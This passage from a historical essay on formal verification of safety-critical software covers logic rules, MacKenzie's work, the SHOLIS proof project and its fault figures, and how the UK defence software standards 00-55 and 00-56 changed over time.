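4. John is not a man. (This is the second half of line 1.)
5. The moon is made of green cheese. (Line 3 offers two possibilities, and line 4 excludes one of them.)

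Some logicians find this unacceptable because John has nothing to do with the moon. But each step uses a rule that looks obvious by itself, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up at least one of those rules.

The principle can matter in software. Suppose that one engineer, thinking in Celsius, writes into the boiler's specification the assumption that no sensor reading will exceed 300. Another, thinking in Fahrenheit, adds that none will be below 400. No reading can satisfy both assumptions. A theorem prover can use this contradiction to derive that any program meets the specification, including one that always outputs zero, so the resulting Formal Proof is worthless even though it breaks no rule.

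The better-known dispute concerns the law of excluded middle, which holds that either a statement or its negation must be true. Mathematicians use it to prove that something exists without finding it. For example, they can prove that there are irrational numbers (numbers that cannot be written as fractions) a and b for which a<sup>b</sup> is rational. By the law, √2<sup>√2</sup> is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, then a = b = √2 is an example. If it is irrational, then a = √2<sup>√2</sup> and b = √2 is an example, because a<sup>b</sup> is √2<sup>2</sup>, which is 2. One of these pairs must be an example, but the proof does not show which.

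Hilbert did not object to such proofs, but L. E. J. Brouwer and other "intuitionists" refused to use them, at least for infinite sets. The boiler proof also splits into two cases, but Brouwer would not have objected to it, because anyone can compare two finite numbers and see which case applies. A proof that began "either this program eventually stops or it runs for ever" would be more contentious, since no general method can determine which is true.

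Both rules were already in use in program proof. HOL relied on excluded middle, and VDM's basic rules allowed anything to be derived from a contradiction. The ministry had listed both systems as approved in its 1989 draft. Yet as of 1993 MacKenzie knew of no proof of a computer system that anyone had rejected because of either rule. Computer scientists chose whatever logic suited the job. He suspected that this tolerance was part of an academic phase and would not last.

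No lawsuit over a rule of logic seems to have followed, though companies could have settled one privately. In *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, the announcement of a talk at Princeton, MacKenzie (2003) promised to discuss "the first litigation" about the meaning of proof and mentioned no second. The apparent absence of a lawsuit is only weak evidence against his prediction, because he had made it conditional on formal proofs becoming more common. As late as 2002, Hayes wrote that people seldom attempted proofs of large programs, so there was little to sue over.

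A better reason to doubt the prediction is that a customer who has bought a worthless proof about the boiler would find it much easier to point out that the assumptions contradict each other than to ask a judge to reject a principle found in nearly every automated reasoning system. A contract can also name the logic or the theorem prover in advance, which leaves the parties little room to argue about rules, but it cannot guarantee that every assumption and definition will match what they meant.

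### Trust in people

MacKenzie's later work dealt more with claims of certainty than with lawsuits. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) distinguished the same two kinds of proof as the ministry had, and suggested that formal proof drew its authority from logic and rigorous argument from mathematics. That makes the ministry's ranking look more like a choice between experts than a technical finding. One mathematician who largely agreed with MacKenzie would have chosen differently. In *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie*, he called logic just another mathematical specialty and said that mathematics needed no foundation.

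The 1996 article also examined how much certainty verification specialists thought they could claim. MacKenzie concluded that commerce and regulation "unwittingly" tempted people to claim certainty, and that they must resist. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive. If a regulator asks for proof, a supplier who announces that a program is "proved correct" has an advantage over one who lists everything the proof assumes. VIPER's advertisements had already made this kind of claim.

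In *Mechanizing Proof*, MacKenzie described two ideals of proof, the traditional one of human mathematicians and the formal, mechanised one. Hayes found him "not at all dogmatic" about which was right. MacKenzie concluded, as quoted in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), that "trust in the computer cannot entirely replace trust in the human collectivity". Clayton drew a harsher lesson from the same history, writing that fifty years of work had produced nothing of significant practical use and had done almost nothing to reduce the risks of using computers.

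Machine-checked proofs have since become far more common, and a dispute in 2026 provided something like a test of both MacKenzie's conclusion and his second prediction. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe ten mathematical results that the AI company OpenAI published that August, each with a proof checked in the theorem prover Lean. One was a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups. Within a day, a critic objected that the groups in the counterexample did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Others found an apparent mistake in the criticism, and people were still arguing four weeks later.

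Brouwer could have objected to the proofs, because they used an axiom of choice from which excluded middle follows in Lean. But the dispute that Kallel and El Louadi describe was about whether the formal statement captured Connes's question. They maintain that no machine can settle this. A machine could compare the question with the formal statement only after the question had been put into formal terms, and somebody would then have to judge whether that translation was faithful. They trace this reasoning to Fetzer, who applied it to physical machines rather than to the meaning of a mathematical question.

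The statements that people needed to check were short. Across all ten results, the proofs were 379 times as long, and the statement about Connes's conjecture was only 223 lines. But it contained 22 definitions that OpenAI had written for it rather than taken from Lean's shared library, and few people know both Lean and the relevant mathematics well enough to judge them.

The dispute illustrates the problem less well than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. By their own account, the formal statement included the disputed condition and defined it in the standard way. Lean had therefore checked that the groups met this condition, which should have answered that objection, even if an expert still had to read the other definitions. The dispute continued anyway, as De Millo and his colleagues might have expected.

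Three months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and within weeks the result had entered the literature. Mathematicians accepted this proof, which people had read, sooner than the one that only machines had checked. But two cases from different fields cannot show that human readers made the difference, and the Erdős result may have been easier to explain.

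## What happened when the standard was applied and revised?

In 1993, MacKenzie thought it was too early to say how 00-55 would affect industry. Praxis was then starting work on the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS), which had to comply with the standard. SHOLIS would help the crews of British naval ships judge whether a helicopter could safely take off or land. In *The Value of Verification*, King, Hammond and two colleagues said they believed it was the first project completed under the 1991 standard. Three of the four had worked on SHOLIS for Praxis, which also sold the programming language and tools the team used. They had an interest in showing that proof worked, but they published detailed figures, including some that did not favour proof.

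### How Praxis built SHOLIS

SHOLIS held a database of safe limits for each type of helicopter and each operation. It continually compared these limits with readings from the ship's sensors and gave an alarm when conditions went outside them. A missing alarm could lead to the loss of a helicopter, and a false alarm might prevent a helicopter already in the air from returning safely.

The team began with more than 4,000 requirements in English and turned them into a 300-page specification in Z and English. They then wrote roughly 150 proofs about the specification and design, which filled some 500 pages. Most of these proofs checked that the specification allowed at least one result in every situation where an operation could take place. For example, if an operation adds one to a counter that must never exceed ten, the proof fails when the counter is already at ten, because no result satisfies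 both conditions. The team also proved that SHOLIS would give an alarm outside the limits and none inside them. All the Z proofs were Rigorous Arguments, which the ministry ranked lower.

The SHOLIS team wrote the program itself in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. SPARK's designers had left out features that make programs hard to reason about, such as pointers and concurrent tasks. Programmers add annotations stating what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. The team wrote 20,000 lines of these annotations for about 27,000 lines of code.

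A tool called the Examiner turned the code and annotations into verification conditions, which are logical statements that must all be true if the code is to do what the annotations require. The boiler program would produce two, one for each path through it:

- If x ≥ y, then x ≥ x, x ≥ y, and (x = x or x = y).
- If x < y, then y ≥ x, y ≥ y, and (y = x or y = y).

The tool has replaced the variable m with the value that the program gives it. The result is ordinary mathematics, which a theorem prover can check without running the program.

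SHOLIS produced about 9,000 verification conditions. About 3,100 concerned the functions and safety properties of the most critical code. The other 5,900 covered the whole program and ruled out run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, because a crash anywhere could stop the critical parts from working. One tool proved about 6,800 automatically. Engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive theorem prover. The exceptions included conditions about hardware that nobody had formally described.

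### What the proofs found

King and colleagues recorded how many faults each phase of the project found and how much of the total effort, 19 person-years, it took. They defined a fault as any error that required a change, from a clerical slip to a system failure. The last column of the table shows the share of faults divided by the share of effort for the phases whose main purpose was to find faults.

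| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.5% | 5% | |
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% | |
| Detailed design, coding and informal testing | 26.5% | 17.5% | |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
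| Acceptance testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Other, mainly management | 8% | 32% | |

Z proof found about as many faults as unit testing, which tests each small piece of a program separately, but unit testing took ten times the effort. The two kinds of proof together took only 6.5% of the effort, which is hard to reconcile with industry's complaint that proof would cost too much.

The order of the phases affects this comparison. Z proof came first, when the most faults were left to find. Code proof was at a disadvantage because the team had already done much of the unit testing. King and colleagues checked a few of the faults that unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof would have caught them too. They had not yet analysed how serious the faults were, so the table counts all faults equally, whether a misspelt name or a missing alarm.

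The most significant faults found during Z proof were in specifications that were consistent but described the wrong behaviour. No proof had failed in these cases. The engineers noticed these faults because they had to work out exactly what the Z meant before they could prove anything about it, and it was not what they had expected. An automatic theorem prover would have missed them, which supports Dijkstra's view that nobody can delegate understanding to a machine. The engineers also found a few contradictions of the kind that would have made the boiler's proof worthless.

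Code proof mostly uncovered run-time errors that could have occurred only in very unlikely circumstances. It also exposed one serious bug, when an attempt to prove a safety property failed because the program could break one of its own rules. A developer then went to the test installation, pressed a few buttons and put the system into a plainly invalid state.

Testing found faults that the proofs could not. Two small but critical calculations contained errors, and SPARK's proof tools could not handle rounding precisely, which had caused the Patriot's clock error. Many of the faults that the team found in validation tests of the whole system came from the requirements or from mistakes in translating them into Z. In those cases the code had correctly implemented a faulty specification, as in the accidents that Leveson studied.

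SHOLIS disproved the prediction at Malvern that the standard wouldn't work, at least for a system of moderate size. But its architecture was simple, and King and colleagues doubted they could have achieved as much with a heavily distributed system. The engineers who did the proofs were experienced mathematicians. Nobody built the same system without proofs for comparison. The figures appeared before the ministry had finished evaluating SHOLIS, so they don't show how safe it was at sea. The customer did not review any of the proofs, so it had to rely on Praxis's engineers, separate verification team and tools.

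The project does offer a partial answer to Clayton's objection that a program's proof goes out of date with the next release. Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, estimated that faster computers could soon repeat all the SHOLIS proofs overnight. Engineers could then rerun the proofs after each change, as they already rerun tests, and work by hand only on those that now failed.

### From methods to safety cases

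On 1 August 1997, the Ministry of Defence replaced the interim standard with Issue 2, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment*. Issue 2 covered all safety-related software, whereas the 1991 text had covered only software classed as safety-critical. McDermid reported in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* that companies' experience with the defence safety standards had led to calls for further change, and that by 2003 there were proposals to rewrite the companion standard, 00-56.

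The rewritten 00-56, Issue 3, came out in January 2005. In *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, Hamilton (2005) describes it as a move away from prescribed processes. Suppliers now had to produce a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, fourteen years after the interim standard appeared.

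A safety case for the boiler might include the proof that the program outputs the higher reading. It would also have to explain why the two sensors are unlikely to fail together, and what would protect people if they did. The supplier could leave out the proof if other evidence were strong enough. This was especially useful for equipment containing ready-made commercial software, whose developers had seldom written a formal specification.

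Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, argued for this approach and cited the ministry's simplified standards as an example. He objected to prescribed methods mainly because nobody had compelling evidence that they made software dependable. In the United States, government agencies record every fatal car accident, and researchers have used these records to show that the height and stiffness of pickup trucks endanger other drivers. No agency kept comparable records for software, so MacKenzie had to compile his own. McDermid likewise asked whether there was evidence that software developed to the stricter levels in safety standards carried less risk.

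Jackson also thought prescribed methods could distract from what mattered. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software was supposed to block reverse thrust in the air, but the requirement was to block it unless the wheels were turning. The plane skidded on a wet runway without its wheels turning, the software blocked reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the end. A proof that the software met its requirement would have succeeded. Jackson wanted developers to state the critical property in terms of the real world, in this case whether the plane was on the ground, and justify every assumption connecting it to the code.

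Two other projects Chapman describes suggest that it matters why a company adopts a method. One team chose SPARK to satisfy a regulator, but wrote its safety-critical control system in another style and planned to convert it after testing. The conversion forced late changes to the code, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements. Lockheed used SPARK from the start for most of the main computer software on its C-130J transport aircraft, and reported saving 80% of the budget for one expensive kind of testing. Chapman, who worked for Praxis, acknowledged that Lockheed's mature methods contributed to the saving. Lockheed also achieved the saving with SPARK's simplest checks, before anyone had done proofs, so the result is better evidence for designing software that tools can analyse than for proof.

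The lack of accident data is a problem for both sides, because nobody can show that safety cases work better than prescribed methods. A goal-based standard does not make proof unnecessary, either. Jackson calculates that a program must pass about 5,000 tests without a failure before we can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand runs. Safety-critical systems need to be far more reliable than that, so a supplier may still find that proof is the best way to produce convincing evidence.

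### The return of 00-55

Under the new regime, suppliers and officials often did not know what evidence would be enough. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues wrote in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that many projects suffered from the lack of guidance. They cited the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, where officials had difficulty determining whether the engine-control and cockpit-display software was safe. The ministry had asked their group at the University of York to write a guide, and the first version came out in August 2009.

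Under the guide, suppliers had to show that the software's safety requirements were right, that the software met them, and that they could trace each requirement from the original hazard down to the code. They also had to show that the software was free of basic errors such as division by zero. The SHOLIS proofs would have been strong evidence that the software met its requirements and had no such errors, but much weaker evidence that the requirements were right.

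Jolliffe (2014) reported in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that useful guidance had "proved elusive despite a number of attempts". The obsolete 00-55 was still one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry decided to reissue it because it wanted clarity and consistency when buying safety-related software.

The new 00-55 appeared in December 2014 as an interim Issue 3 and covered both software and programmable hardware, which it called "programmable elements". Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2015), said that 00-55 and 00-56 together now provided "a clear requirement", which allowed the regulator to update its own rules. But the ministry did not bring back the old demand for proof. *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's purchasing organisation, DE&S, explained that the standard set five objectives and relied on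 existing civil standards for the methods.

The current version is Issue 5, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). It sets six objectives. Suppliers must define safety requirements, preserve their intent as they break them down into detail, demonstrate that the product satisfies them, and deal with any hazardous behaviour. Suppliers' confidence that they have done these things must match the risk. The sixth objective, added since 2015, concerns programmable elements that adapt their behaviour. None of the six requires formal methods. The preferred way to comply is to follow an established civil standard, though a supplier may propose and justify an alternative.

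The Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions, shows how officials now apply Issue 5. It repeats the argument that testing cannot show the absence of bugs, which was a central reason for demanding proof in 1991. But it concludes that the only workable remedy is a rigorous development process, and it does not mention formal methods. An independent evaluator must check the supplier's evidence. The code adds that suppliers and officials often fail to agree before signing a contract on which civil standard to use and how much evidence to provide, so the reissued standard has not entirely solved the problem that led to its reissue.

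The Ministry of Defence has also tightened the wording of 00-56, which still requires safety cases. In Issue 8, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the ministry changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. Officials can still tailor the requirements to each contract.

### Formal methods in the civil standards

Because the ministry prescribes no method, whether a supplier must use formal methods depends largely on the civil standard it adopts. The first standard listed in the munitions code is IEC 61508, the international standard that Mr Morley asked about in 1989.

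IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels and rates techniques for each. It highly recommends formal methods at the top level, and recommends them less strongly or not at all at the lower ones. A supplier can omit a highly recommended technique if it gives good reasons, so the standard is more flexible than the 1991 one but still favours particular methods. It is also easier to satisfy superficially than the 1991 standard, which defined what it meant by a Formal Proof. Under IEC 61508, a company could draw its design in a graphical notation, generate the code automatically and arguably claim to have used formal methods without proving anything.

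The techniques have improved greatly since SHOLIS. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes two programs that had become standard examples. One is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose designers proved that it does everything its specification requires. The other is CompCert, a compiler that provably preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The SHOLIS team had no such compiler, and switched off part of theirs after finding a bug in it. Fisher and colleagues attributed the progress partly to faster computers, better automation, and developing code and proofs together instead of verifying finished programs.

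Civil aviation gives companies a financial reason to use proof. Under a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a supplier can replace some testing with formal analysis, as AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains for SPARK. But Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, wrote that no certification project had acknowledged using the supplement in the five years since its adoption. Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, so he had good reason to publicise a success. He thought a major obstacle was that people had not agreed on how to apply the supplement, although suitable tools already existed.
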